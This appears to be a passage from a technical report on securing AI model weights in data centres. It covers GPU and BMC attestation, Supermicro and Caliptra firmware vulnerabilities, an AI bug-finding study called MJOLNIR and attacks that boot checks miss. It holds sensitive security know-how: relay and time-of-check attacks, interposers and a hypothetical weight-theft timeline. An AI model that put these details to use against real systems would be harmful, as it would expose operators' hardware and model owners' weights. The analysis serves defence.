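For sensitive work, the operator switches the GPU into a confidential mode that blocks the host from the GPU's protected memory and most of its control registers. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading about 4.2 million register addresses on an H100. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. NVIDIA has not published what these registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether leaving them readable is safe.

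### From the identity key to the verifier

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU's fuses. The GPU also derives an attestation key from a fused secret and its firmware measurements, much as in DICE, and signs that key's certificate with the identity key. The check then takes five steps:

1. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates, which leads from NVIDIA's root through the GPU model and the individual GPU to the attestation key.
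2. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could have supplied a false one. It also asks an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
3. It sends a nonce, and the GPU returns a signed report with 64 measurement records and the version numbers of its driver and VBIOS. The VBIOS is boot firmware stored on the GPU board.
4. It downloads NVIDIA's expected values for those versions, in signed files called reference integrity manifests.
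5. It compares the measurements with the expected values. If they match, the user can set the GPU to its ready state, in which it accepts programs.

The verifier can be a program in the customer's virtual machine or a service that NVIDIA runs. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* gives the same procedure for a single GPU from Blackwell, the generation after Hopper.

In step 4, the verifier chooses the expected values according to the version the GPU reports. Old firmware can therefore pass by matching its own manifest, unless NVIDIA has revoked that manifest's certificate or the key service sets a minimum version.

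### What a valid GPU report covers

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results that the verifier can pass on. Together they establish that:

- a genuine NVIDIA GPU signed the report in answer to this nonce
- the certificates are valid and NVIDIA has not revoked them
- the measurements match the manifests for the reported driver and VBIOS versions
- secure boot and the debugging features are on or off, as reported

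The measurements cover the VBIOS, the fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, but not the driver itself, despite the name "driver manifest". A user on NVIDIA's developer forum loaded a modified driver and found that the GPU still passed (*What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*). A reply in the thread confirmed that NVIDIA's attestation does not check the driver directly.

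This omission matters because the driver negotiates the keys that protect data on its way to the GPU. A tampered driver could leak those keys, or the weights, while the GPU produced a report that showed nothing wrong. The host processor's attestation therefore has to cover the driver and the program that runs the model. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a check that needs two reports, one from the GPU and one from Intel's TDX, a trusted execution environment for virtual machines.

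A failed check does not always indicate tampering. On some Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA repairs faulty memory by permanently switching off a channel, which changes the measurements. NVIDIA warned that this could cause healthy GPUs to fail attestation with certain driver versions.

### Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's own accelerators

Much less is public about the accelerators that cloud companies design for themselves. Google says Caliptra helps it establish trust in the firmware on its chips, and names its tensor processing units (TPUs) alongside CPUs and GPUs. It also says some of its machine-learning infrastructure uses proprietary methods to protect data in transit. It does not say which TPU generations contain Caliptra, what the measurements include or whether a customer can see them.

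There seems to be no public account of how Amazon's Trainium or Microsoft's Maia boots and attests. AWS says the Nitro Controller verifies a server's system firmware, but it is unclear whether this includes firmware inside a Trainium chip. Kelly's slides on Azure's hardware security do not mention Maia. Microsoft has committed to Caliptra for chips of its own design, which may include Maia. The companies may well check these accelerators internally, but an outsider has no basis for trusting them as much as an NVIDIA GPU with a documented attestation report.

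### Network and offload cards

A card on the PCIe bus can usually read and write host memory without involving the processor. Servers use an IOMMU, a circuit that limits which memory each device can reach. Google configures the IOMMU to stop "PCIe screamers", malicious devices that send arbitrary requests over the bus. In a trusted execution environment, an ordinary card can reach only the memory that the virtual machine has marked as shared.

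If the host encrypts data before sending it to the network card, a compromised card receives only ciphertext. Offload cards can be more sensitive because they take over some of the host's work, sometimes including encryption. Google's Titanium offload processors encrypt both network traffic and stored data, so they receive some data before it is encrypted. Google protects them with Titan or Caliptra. An owner who encrypts model weights before uploading them depends much less on these cards.

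NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes SPDM attestation on the ConnectX-7, -8 and -9 network cards and on BlueField-3, a network card with its own general-purpose processor. NVIDIA publishes the expected measurements, so operators can build their own verifiers.

Verifying even a switch between GPUs can require several reports. In NVIDIA's GB200 NVL system, a switch tray holds two switch chips, a small CPU, a programmable chip and a BMC. According to NVIDIA, five external roots of trust measure the firmware of these parts, and a TPM measures the boot loaders of the tray's operating system. The BMC can collect the five firmware reports, but the TPM's report has to come through the tray's operating system. A verifier that queries only the BMC therefore misses the boot loader measurements.

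### How a compromised BMC threatens the host

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that someone who logs in to a BMC can control the host's screen and keyboard remotely, update its boot firmware and GPU firmware, and turn it on or off.

A root of trust such as Titan would catch altered boot firmware. The BMC's debugging connections are harder to defend against, because they give it privileged access to the processor for diagnosing faults. If such a connection exposes memory, an intruder could use it to read the weights from a running server without changing the host's firmware, so the host's measurements would stay correct.

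Microsoft designed its Hydra BMC partly to control this access. The chip's built-in root of trust has a DICE identity and controls which internal components the BMC may use. It can monitor activity in the rest of the BMC and set the security configuration over a one-way bridge. In Russinovich and Kelly's example, a debug interface opens temporarily, and only after the BMC has attested. In newer Azure servers, Hydra is part of the control module, which Microsoft calls the Datacenter Secure Control Module.

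Google focuses on limiting who can connect to the BMC. Its BMCs accept only two protocols, TLS and ALTS, Google's own counterpart to TLS. On machines that use another company's design, such as Google's X4 instances, an offload processor relays the management traffic specific to that design, so Google does not have to trust the manufacturer's login system. Google also leaves debug ports off its own boards.

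NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks the BMC from accessing customers' data on the GPU, leaving it only basic information about the card's health. It also disables JTAG, a common hardware debugging connection. These restrictions protect weights in GPU memory, but weights in host memory depend on the processor's own isolation.

### Proving that the reports belong together

A large model can occupy dozens of accelerators, each with its own identity and report, which gives an intruder another way to mount a relay attack. Suppose one of a server's eight GPUs runs altered firmware and relays the verifier's challenge to an unaltered GPU in another server. The verifier receives eight reports with genuine signatures and correct measurements, even though the altered GPU, which is about to receive the model's weights, has never attested.

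Encryption can defeat this relay if only the GPU that signed the report can decrypt the data. The driver and an H100 use SPDM to agree on a secret, from which they derive 44 keys for the traffic between them. If the driver confirms that the GPU holding these keys signed the report, the tampered GPU gets only ciphertext from the host. However, Hopper GPUs such as the H100 do not encrypt the data they send each other over NVLink, so the tampered GPU might still receive parts of the model from its neighbours. Blackwell GPUs can encrypt this link.

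The host's report can also include the GPUs' reports. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that puts the GPU evidence in a field of the TDX report, so that one signature covers both. The verifier still relies on the software in the virtual machine to collect evidence from the right GPUs, so it has to check that software's measurements too.

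The wiring can also help expose a relayed report. Each GPU in an eight-GPU H100 server connects to all four switch chips. NVIDIA's GPU reports can list identifiers for these links, and according to NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims*, the switches can list their links to the GPUs. In the relay example, the borrowed report would name switches in the other server, so the two lists would not match. But these fields are optional, and NVIDIA's descriptions of them do not explain whether a tampered GPU could give a switch a false identifier.

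The task grows quickly with system size. If every pair of GPUs needs its own key, eight GPUs need 28 keys and 72 GPUs need 2,556. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that works as one large computer, has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, so there are 108 processors to attest, plus switches and network cards. Nertney and Gilson (2026), both of NVIDIA, list relay and substitution attacks among the challenges they have met in attesting such systems. Formats also differ, and *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Xia and Yu, 2026) proposes a common one for the combined results of Intel virtual machines and NVIDIA GPUs in Azure.

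*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that even a complete set of linked reports does not reveal where the hardware is. If someone moved a genuine rack to another building, its firmware reports could look the same. The operator needs to keep separate, accurate records of which devices belong in which machine, such as Google's per-machine policies.

### How current accelerators compare with the SL5 draft

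*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what accelerators would need to protect model weights from the most capable states. The term SL5, or Security Level 5, comes from RAND's work on model weights. The March 2026 draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

| Draft requirement for accelerators | What NVIDIA Blackwell offers | Result |
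|---|---|---|
| A root of trust with a hardware identity and attestation | A fused signing key and signed firmware measurements | Largely met |
| Memory isolation controlled by the accelerator | Isolation that depends on a CPU trusted execution environment | Not met |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Encrypted NVLink for up to eight GPUs | Met within an eight-GPU server |
| Signature checks on all code, including the programs that run the model | Code verification that depends on a CPU trusted execution environment | Not met |
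| Tamper protection for compute cores and memory | A threat model that excludes sophisticated physical attacks | No evidence that it is met |

The GPU blocks direct reads by the host, but the finding on memory isolation concerns the virtual machine on the CPU, which holds the session keys and has full authority to configure the GPU. According to Gu and colleagues, an attacker who compromises that virtual machine effectively defeats the GPU's protection too. Under the draft, the accelerator would instead block access whatever the host does. Weights would arrive encrypted and become readable only inside the accelerator, which would encrypt any confidential data again before the host could reach it.

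Newer hardware encrypts more of the system but still appears to depend on the CPU. VentureBeat reports that Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every bus across its GPUs, CPUs and NVLink connections, well beyond Blackwell's eight GPUs. But in CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, an NVIDIA representative says the CPU's confidential computing feature makes the rack-wide protection possible. This suggests that the owner still has to trust the CPU, though a press briefing is weaker evidence than a specification.

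Another development, trusted I/O, lets the GPU access the virtual machine's private memory directly once the GPU has attested. Today, data passes between the two in encrypted form through a shared area of memory. Direct access is faster and leaves fewer places where programmers can forget to encrypt data. However, malicious GPU firmware could also read the virtual machine's memory, so the GPU's attestation becomes more important.

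Thiergart and colleagues cite Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, as evidence that an accelerator can protect its memory without trusting the CPU. Getting such a design into commercial chips would take years, and buyers have to ask for the features before the chip design is final. The task force behind the draft wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and it lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available by then. It also wants buyers to test a sample of the chips before accepting them. The tests would include trying to read protected memory from the host and trying to load unsigned firmware.

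## Flaws in the roots of trust themselves

If an attacker can make the root of trust accept bad firmware, every later check relies on that mistake. Even if each system follows its rules, the chip may sign a false report that the server is healthy, the scheduler may give the server work, and the key service may send it the key to a model's weights.

The remedy depends on where the flaw is. Engineers can fix a flaw in updatable firmware by signing a new release, and operators can then refuse the old one. A flaw in the boot ROM or the circuits around it stays in every chip already made. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI bug-finding in roots of trust, cites unfixable boot flaws in Apple devices and the Nintendo Switch as precedents. An operator with flawed chips can try to block whatever else the attack requires, keep the machines away from sensitive work, or replace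 them.

### Supermicro's repeated patches

The 2025 problems at Supermicro, which sells servers and motherboards, show how a board can have a root of trust that leaves most of the firmware unprotected. Supermicro's design is separate from those of AWS, Google and Microsoft, so these problems are not evidence about Nitro, Titan or Cerberus.

In January 2025, Supermicro released patches for three flaws that NVIDIA's security researchers had found in its baseboard management controllers (BMCs). *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025), an analysis from the security firm Binarly, explains one of them, CVE-2024-10237. The BMC should install an update only if Supermicro's signature matches the firmware. But the BMC relied on a table inside the uploaded file to determine which parts of the firmware the signature covered. An attacker with administrator access to the BMC could exploit this to install malicious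 firmware and gain lasting control of both the BMC and the server's main operating system.

Supermicro's patch restricted what the table could contain. Binarly bypassed the restrictions, so the flaw received a second identifier, CVE-2025-7937, and Supermicro attempted another fix.

Binarly also examined another board, the X13SEM-F, which has a root-of-trust feature for its BMC firmware, according to Supermicro's documentation. This board's update check had a similar flaw, CVE-2025-6198. When the BMC started, the root of trust checked only the boot loader, not the kernel that the boot loader then started. An altered kernel that had passed the faulty update check could therefore run at every boot. Binarly confirmed this on a real board.

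Supermicro patched both flaws in September 2025 and knew of no attacks that had used them, according to SecurityWeek's *Patch Bypassed for Supermicro Vulnerability Allowing BMC Hack*. But the fix for CVE-2025-6198 was incomplete too. Binarly reported another bypass, CVE-2025-12007, in October and published the details in January 2026 in *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*. It again let altered firmware past the root-of-trust feature.

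The X13SEM-F also accepted old firmware, so an attacker could undo a patch. Ivanov found that it allowed a downgrade from version 01.04.15 to 01.02.33, and Binarly later found that the latest release still allowed one to 01.03.47.

The update flaws all arose because the file being checked contained the rules for checking it. The Cerberus design avoids this mistake by putting the list of regions to hash in a separately signed manifest. Whoever writes the manifest could still omit a region by accident, but someone who uploads a firmware image cannot edit the list.

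### Caliptra's 2026 advisories

Caliptra's maintainers disclosed five numbered vulnerabilities between June and August 2026:

| Advisory | Severity | Type of flaw | Possible consequence | Can a firmware update fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-5818 | High | Firmware misreads the result of a function | Unverified firmware gets into the chip's control unit | Yes |
| CVE-2026-6458 | Medium | Missing step in an encryption routine | Changes to the start of some encrypted messages go unnoticed | Yes |
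| CVE-2026-7328 | Medium | Missing permission check | Denial of service, and possibly more | Yes |
| CVE-2026-11835 | Medium | Firmware can change between the check and the loading | Altered firmware runs while attestation reports the original | No, the flaw is in the ROM |
| CVE-2026-11836 | Low | Debug-unlock token not tied to one device | A token for one chip unlocks another under the same authority | Only in part, because the ROM has the flaw too |

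CVE-2026-11835 matters most for attestation, despite its medium rating. According to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry *CVE-2026-11835* (2026), the flaw is in the ROM code that loads Caliptra's own firmware when Caliptra restarts for an update. In subsystem mode, where Caliptra also controls the rest of the chip's firmware, the new firmware waits in memory outside Caliptra while the ROM checks it. The ROM should accept firmware only from a staging area set by the chip maker, but the affected versions do not confirm the location. If another part of the chip can write to the memory holding the firmware, the firmware can change after the ROM checks it and before the ROM loads it, which is known as a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

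Suppose the approved firmware's hash begins with 3c and the altered copy's with e7. The ROM records 3c but loads the altered copy. When a verifier sends a nonce, it receives a new, genuine signature on a report containing 3c. The measurement matches the verifier's policy but describes code that is not running, so a stricter list of approved hashes would not help.

The damage could extend to the rest of the chip. Caliptra derives keys from the measurements of its firmware, so the altered firmware would probably receive the keys intended for the approved version. It could then sign false measurements for other components. The advisory does not mention this possibility, although it rates the potential damage to integrity as high in its severity score.

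According to NVD, the attack requires compromised firmware in the Manufacturer Control Unit, the small processor that runs the chip maker's code, and that unit must be able to write to unprotected memory that Caliptra can reach. These conditions help explain the flaw's severity score of 5.6 out of 10. An outsider could not use the flaw to break in, but an attacker who had already broken in could use it to hide the compromise from the verifier.

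Another flaw could help an attacker reach that position. OSV's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a mistake in Caliptra's runtime firmware that lets an attacker bypass its check of the control unit's firmware during a live update. NVIDIA's security researchers found the flaw, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026) lists firmware versions 2.0.2 and 2.1.1 as unaffected. Release 2.1.0 had both this flaw and the one in the ROM. The two advisories do not describe a combined attack, and such an attack might fail on a particular chip, but the possibility is a good reason to treat the medium rating with caution.

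CVE-2026-7328 affects the runtime firmware of Caliptra 2.1.0, which accepted certain mailbox commands without properly checking their sender or the memory addresses they contained. An attacker with some privileges on the chip could use this to stop Caliptra from working. OSV's *CVE-2026-7328* (2026) notes that any further effect depends on how the chip maker has integrated Caliptra. MacDonald and colleagues say the flaw could also give an attacker access to arbitrary memory.

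### Whether the flawed ROM is in finished chips

No public source names a product that contains the ROM affected by CVE-2026-11835, and the dates suggest that few servers had it when the advisory appeared. The Caliptra 2.1 hardware design came out in October 2025. OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026) lists affected software releases from 7 February to 19 March 2026, and the advisory followed at the start of August. Chip makers usually need more than six months to take a server chip from finished design to volume production. A company could still have sent a chip design with this ROM to the factory before the advisory, and that chip may reach data centres later.

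The known products provide little further evidence. Axiado's Caliptra 1.0 option is outside the affected range, and the makers of the AST1840 management controller have not publicly said which ROM release of Caliptra 2.x it contains. In December 2025, Menting wrote in *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* that vendors had not yet announced individual product lines, which seems to overlook the management chips. MacDonald and colleagues say Caliptra is in production use but do not give versions.

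The public records also disagree about which release is safe. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026) lists ROM 2.1.1 as affected and 2.1.2 as unaffected, while OSV lists 2.1.1 as both the last affected version and the version with the fix. A chip maker that relied on the wrong entry and put ROM 2.1.1 into silicon could not correct the mistake with an update, as it could with ordinary software.

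The question is less pressing for the runtime firmware flaws because an operator can update the firmware in a finished chip. The operator then has to confirm that every chip in the fleet received the update.

### How well AI finds these bugs

An early prototype of MJOLNIR, an AI system for finding bugs in roots of trust, discovered CVE-2026-7328. The version that MacDonald and colleagues tested in November 2026 gives different tasks to several AI agents:

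1. One agent surveys the project and summarises its structure, its trust boundaries and any deliberate safeguards that might look like mistakes. The agents also receive a description of the project's threats, at most 90 lines long.
2. Auditor agents each examine one source file and suggest possible bugs.
3. Another agent merges suggestions that have the same cause.
4. A sceptical reviewer rejects those that the code does not support.
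5. For each remaining bug, an agent tries to write a test that triggers it in the project's own simulator or test system.
6. An automatic check confirms that the agent changed only test code, and the reviewer examines the result.

The project summary matters because secure code often looks odd. OpenTitan, for example, stores "true" and "false" as 0x739 and 0x1d4 instead of 1 and 0. The two values differ in eight bits, so an attacker who flips a single bit can't turn one into the other. Without the summary, a bug-finder may report such safeguards as pointless or fail to notice when one is missing. Many serious bugs in roots of trust never cause a crash, so tools that detect only crashes miss them.

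MacDonald and colleagues ran the system on about 72,000 lines of code from Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security bugs. Nine runs on Caliptra's runtime firmware found 37 of these, and single scans of other code found the rest: 9 in Caliptra's control-unit software, 8 in OpenTitan and 10 in OpenPRoT.

The total of 64 counts some bugs more than once because several runs found them. Three runs with Gemini 3.8 Flash produced 24 confirmed findings but only about 16 distinct issues. The total also includes missing safeguards that an attacker could exploit only with some further ability, such as physical access.

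In the study, precision is the share of labelled findings that experts judged to be real. On Caliptra's runtime firmware, precision was 24 out of 24 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, 10 out of 12 with Gemini 4 Argon and 3 out of 3 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Simpler single-agent searches with Gemini 3.8 Flash had a precision of 67% to 79%.

These figures are less certain than they seem because the experts often disagreed about what counted as a security bug. When more than one maintainer judged the same finding, pairs of them agreed only 51% of the time. MacDonald and colleagues settled 26 disputes themselves, and 6 of the 24 confirmed Flash findings depended on those decisions. Without the disputed cases, Flash still scores 18 out of 18.

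A second test used 34 known security bugs in Caliptra that the maintainers had fixed after both Gemini models' training data ended. MJOLNIR found 17 of them with Gemini 4 Argon, its strongest model on this test, including all five with CVE numbers. The best single-agent search with the same model found 12. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, MJOLNIR found 10. An auditor agent using Flash identified CVE-2026-11835, but the reviewer dismissed it at the final stage. A clean result from one scan is therefore weak evidence that code is safe. Repeating the scan helps, since 16 of the 25 issues found across five Flash runs appeared in only one run.

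#### What this means for defenders and attackers

One run on Caliptra's runtime firmware took under two hours with Gemini 4 Argon and cost about $31. At that price, defenders can afford to scan every proposed change to the code. Three root-of-trust projects already do this, and MJOLNIR examined more than 800 of their changes in four months.

Attackers can afford this kind of work too, especially when the source code is public. The models' built-in restrictions did little to prevent it, with 11 refusals across 34 runs. An attacker would still have to turn a finding into an attack on a real server. MJOLNIR's tests run in simulators and test programs, and many of the flaws are useful only to someone who already controls another part of the chip.

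MacDonald and colleagues argue that the benefits outweigh the risk of misuse, since attackers can already use general-purpose models and similar public tools. The argument is strong for code that maintainers can still change, but weaker for a ROM already in silicon, which may stay in use for years while models get better at finding flaws. A ROM that passes every scan in 2026 could have a flaw that a model finds in 2029, when nobody can correct it. Chip makers therefore have a strong reason to run repeated scans with several models before manufacturing begins, since a few hundred dollars of computing is very little compared with the cost of replacing a fleet.

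Five of the confirmed findings are in the hardware design of OpenTitan's Earl Grey chip. OpenTitan is already in Chromebooks, but MacDonald and colleagues do not say whether any finished chips contain these five bugs. They are withholding the details while the projects prepare fixes.

### Audits, proofs and revocation

Human reviewers found a flaw very similar to CVE-2026-11835 three years earlier, in 2023, when Microsoft hired NCC Group to examine Caliptra's code before version 1.0. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler et al., 2023) lists 26 findings from 30 person-days of testing. None was critical, two were high-risk and 13 were informational. One high-risk finding was in the ROM, where a malicious host chip could make Caliptra verify clean firmware and then load a different copy. The other was in the DICE Protection Environment, where a change made for one component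 could affect the keys that signed for another.

By October 2023, Caliptra's developers had fixed almost everything the audit found and accepted the risk of one informational finding. But the same type of ROM flaw appeared in later code for version 2.1. The audit covered only the code that existed at the time, and Caliptra has since added a subsystem.

The reviewers also acknowledged limits to their work. The hardware design was outside the formal scope. Caliptra's firmware is written in Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors, but it contains hundreds of sections marked "unsafe", in which the programmer must prevent some of those errors. The reviewers found too many of these sections to check them all, so they concentrated on those an attacker could reach.

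The review followed the rules of the Open Compute Project's Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (SAFE) programme. Under SAFE, a device maker hires an approved outside firm, which issues a short signed report tied to the hash of the firmware it examined. A buyer can compare that hash with the measurement a device reports. This makes it harder for a vendor to have one version audited and ship another, but even a small update changes the hash and leaves the new version without a matching report. A talk listed by CHIPS Alliance for the October 2026 summit proposed extending SAFE's records to give each package in a BMC's firmware its own entry in a public log.

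Formal verification can give a stronger guarantee than an audit, because a proof covers every possible input, not just the cases a reviewer thinks of. AWS has proved that the Nitro Controller's code for reading control messages from the network is free of memory-safety errors, whatever the input or configuration file. This removes a large class of attacks from the Controller's network-facing part.

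A proof of memory safety would not rule out the flaws described in Caliptra's advisories, though. CVE-2026-7328 is a missing permission check, which can occur without any memory corruption. AWS does not specify in its whitepaper which properties it proved about the Controller's boot ROM. A proof that the ROM always runs exactly the firmware it checked would be more relevant to CVE-2026-11835.

Caliptra's hardware also goes through formal verification. Bryankel says that independent firms do this work and that the project publishes its test results. But CVE-2026-11835 is in the software stored in the ROM, so checks of the circuit design could easily miss it.

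Once a flaw is known, operators can revoke the old firmware by raising the minimum security version number. The X13SEM-F shows what can happen without such revocation. Revocation works for CVE-2026-5818 and CVE-2026-7328 but not for CVE-2026-11835, because the same ROM loads every firmware release. An operator could reject the identity certificates of all affected chips, but that would effectively take the servers out of service. It is more practical to keep the control unit's firmware sound and prevent it from writing to memory that Caliptra might load from.

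### Open and closed designs

Caliptra has five numbered vulnerabilities from 2026 and dozens of other confirmed findings, while much less has been published about flaws in Nitro or Titan. This difference is weak evidence that Nitro and Titan are safer, because the number of published bugs also depends on how many people looked and what they were free to publish. Outsiders can download Caliptra's code and test it for a few dollars, but they cannot do this with AWS's or Google's firmware, and either company can find and fix a flaw without announcing it.

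Secrecy makes an attacker's work harder, but it gives little protection once the firmware is available. An attacker who wants to search Nitro's firmware must first obtain it, and AWS stores it on an encrypted drive inside its own data centres. Binarly, however, found the Supermicro flaws in firmware images for products on general sale, and MacDonald and colleagues cite several AI systems that search for vulnerabilities in compiled firmware without the source code. An insider or a state might obtain a closed chip's code when the outside researchers who would have reported its bugs could not.

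A company can also run AI bug-finders on closed code. MJOLNIR works with models on a company's own computers, so the code can stay in-house. Google and AWS may well search their firmware more thoroughly than volunteers search Caliptra's, but outsiders cannot confirm this. In Caliptra's case, anyone can read what NCC Group examined, what it found and which fixes followed. This record justifies more confidence in how Caliptra's developers handle flaws, but it does not show that Caliptra has fewer flaws than a closed chip. For outsiders to make a similar judgement about Nitro or Titan, AWS and Google would have to publish the scope of their outside audits, the properties they have proved, and the serious flaws they have fixed.

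## What boot checks miss after boot and under physical access

A boot measurement records which code a server loaded, but not what the server has done since. An intruder can break into a running program, or a technician can attach a device to the server's memory, without changing any measurement.

### A server that passes its check at 09:00

In this hypothetical day, an intruder attacks the program that runs a model on a cloud server:

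- **09:00** The server boots approved software, passes attestation with a measurement of 5d20, and receives the key to the weights.
- **12:00** The intruder exploits an unknown bug in the serving program and takes control of it. The program can read the unencrypted weights.
- **12:10** The verifier sends a new nonce. The security chip signs it together with the measurement, which is still 5d20, and the server passes.
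- **12:30** The intruder has finished copying the weights. At 10 gigabits per second, a one-terabyte file takes just over 13 minutes.
- **18:00** The server reboots, which clears the intruder's code from memory. It loads the same approved software and passes again.

The report at 12:10 is genuine, but its measurement is of the software that booted at 09:00. Hashing the program's file again at 12:10 would not detect the intruder's change, because the intruder changed only the copy in memory.

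The reboot removes the intruder but leaves the bug in place, so the same attack would work again at 18:05. It also can't recover the weights or any passwords the intruder found.

If the intruder instead alters the kernel on disk to survive the reboot, the 12:10 check still passes because the altered kernel has not booted yet. When the server reboots at 18:00, either verified boot blocks the altered kernel, or the kernel's measurement fails to match and the server gets no credentials. Google considers such attempts at lasting access likely to fail because a machine must match its policy before it can host production work after a reboot.

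### Attacks that use approved code

Attestation evidence does not reveal a bug in signed software, because the bug was already in the file the operator approved. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, a guide to running encrypted models on attested GPUs, lists vulnerable model-serving code among the threats the design does not cover. The design does protect against an administrator who tries to read the workload's memory and someone who steals files from the server's storage.

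Stolen credentials don't change the measurements either. If an intruder logs in with an administrator's password, the server runs the approved login program and gives the intruder whatever access the administrator had. Google requires more than one person to approve administrative actions, so an intruder can do less with a single stolen account. It is also adding regional information to more of its internal credentials, so that someone who breaks in at one site needs several credentials to go further.

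An authorised user can also misuse the serving program. For example, someone permitted to use its function for saving a copy of the model could send the copy to the wrong place. This would not change the program's hash. If the permitted destinations are listed in a measured settings file, a verifier can detect a change to that file after the next boot, but it can't detect a destination supplied in an ordinary command.

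The owner of the weights can reduce these risks by approving a smaller program, ideally one with no export function or remote login. Attestation then proves that the server loaded this program and not a more permissive one.

### Updates without a reboot

Cloud companies change some software while servers are running, which can make the boot record out of date. AWS, for example, can update the firmware on its Nitro Cards this way.

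Suppose a server boots version 5 of a hypervisor, which has a measurement of 2f, and engineers later patch the hypervisor to version 6 in memory. The register still holds 2f, so a verifier can't use it to tell whether the server was patched. The verifier must either reject servers that are already fixed or accept servers that missed the patch.

Before software applies a patch, it can add the patch's measurement to the register, much as Caliptra keeps a cumulative record of its own updates. But an intruder who already controls the hypervisor could report a patch without applying it. Card firmware is easier to record reliably if the card has its own root of trust, which can measure the new firmware without relying on the host.

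Live migration avoids the problem. The cloud company moves running virtual machines to another server, then patches and reboots the empty one, so its measurements are accurate again. Google says it can do this on supported hosts while keeping a confidential virtual machine's memory encrypted. It is less clear how well this would work for a large model, because much of its data is in the memory of several GPUs.

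No public account seems to explain how AWS, Google or Microsoft record a hypervisor patch that they apply without a reboot, so outsiders can't tell whether these companies' verifiers would distinguish a patched server from an unpatched one.

### How re-attestation and revocation shorten exposure

Frequent attestation catches a server that has rebooted into the wrong software or whose approved software has since been found vulnerable. It would not catch an intruder who broke into the server after it booted, even if the verifier checked every minute.

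Revocation can affect a server that is still running. According to Google Cloud, when Google replaces the credentials sealed to a vulnerable kernel, it also revokes the old ones. A server already running that kernel has decrypted its old credential, so with sealing alone it could keep using the credential until it expired. Once other machines receive the revocation, they stop accepting that credential.

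Regular reboots limit how long an intruder can stay in memory. If servers restart every 30 days, an intruder may have up to a month to collect customers' data and wait for newer models. With daily restarts, the intruder has to break in again each day. But neither schedule prevents someone from stealing a terabyte in 13 minutes. Limiting outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second would help more, because the same theft would then take more than nine days.

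### What a person at the server can reach

Google's server design places the trust boundary at the chip package, so every connector, cable and circuit board is untrusted. Someone could attach an interposer to the wires between packages.

| Point of access | Risk | Documented defence | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the boot flash | An interposer supplies altered firmware after the check | A root of trust inside the chip, such as Caliptra | The chip must run the same copy that it measured |
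| Link to the TPM | An interposer falsifies measurements or copies secrets | Project Kirkland's encrypted link | Older servers may not have it |
| Debug port | A debugging tool reads or controls the processor | No debug connector on the board, and measured debug settings | Settings could change after the measurement |
| USB and PCIe connectors | A malicious device reads host memory | No unnecessary connectors, limits on memory access, and encrypted PCIe links | The server still needs some PCIe devices |
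| Memory modules | Someone removes a module before its contents fade, or taps the memory bus | Memory encryption | Memory-bus attacks can still succeed |
| Flash chips and cards | A replacement part carries malicious firmware | Measurements and hardware identities that the operator checks against its records | Some parts have no identity to check |

Google needs debugging to keep its servers working, but describes it as giving the highest conceivable level of access to data. Caliptra measures the debug settings and reports them to Google's control plane, which admits only machines in the intended state. Google's boards also signal when someone inserts or removes a bus connector. This can reveal tampering between boots, when there is no new boot measurement to reveal it.

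Google encrypts memory even on some machines without confidential computing, at smaller sites where it has less confidence in physical security. This protects the data in a memory module if someone freezes the module and carries it away.

Memory encryption does not cover the weights in a GPU's own memory. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models in GPU memory, explains that encrypting it would slow down every access too much. The memory is inside the GPU's package, so inserting an interposer is harder than on an ordinary memory module. But a flaw in the GPU's access controls would expose readable weights.

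### Project Kirkland and the link to the TPM

A separate TPM receives measurements and returns secrets over wires on the server board, where an attacker with physical access could insert a device called an interposer. Suppose the TPM is set to release a key only if the firmware's measurement is 3c, and altered firmware produces e7. The interposer could change e7 to 3c on the way to the TPM, which would then release the key. The interposer could also copy the key on its way to the processor during a normal boot.

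Microsoft announced Project Kirkland with Google, Infineon and Intel in 2022 to prevent this. According to Russinovich, it uses cryptography to authenticate the sender of commands to the TPM and to protect secrets sent over the wires. It requires new firmware for the TPM and the processor's root of trust, but no new hardware. The partners planned to publish the method and work with the Trusted Computing Group to standardise it.

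The announcement did not say which Azure servers would use Kirkland. In 2024, Google Cloud was still developing a standard defence against active interposers, based on TPM commands, the DICE Protection Environment and Caliptra. The companies had identified the problem and demonstrated a solution, but this is not evidence that all their servers use it.

### Memory-bus attacks in 2025 and 2026

Trusted execution environments also encrypt a workload's memory, which should stop anyone who taps the memory bus from reading the data. Besides TDX, Intel offers SGX, which protects individual programs. AMD's equivalent of TDX is SEV-SNP. Academic researchers have defeated all three with cheap interposers.

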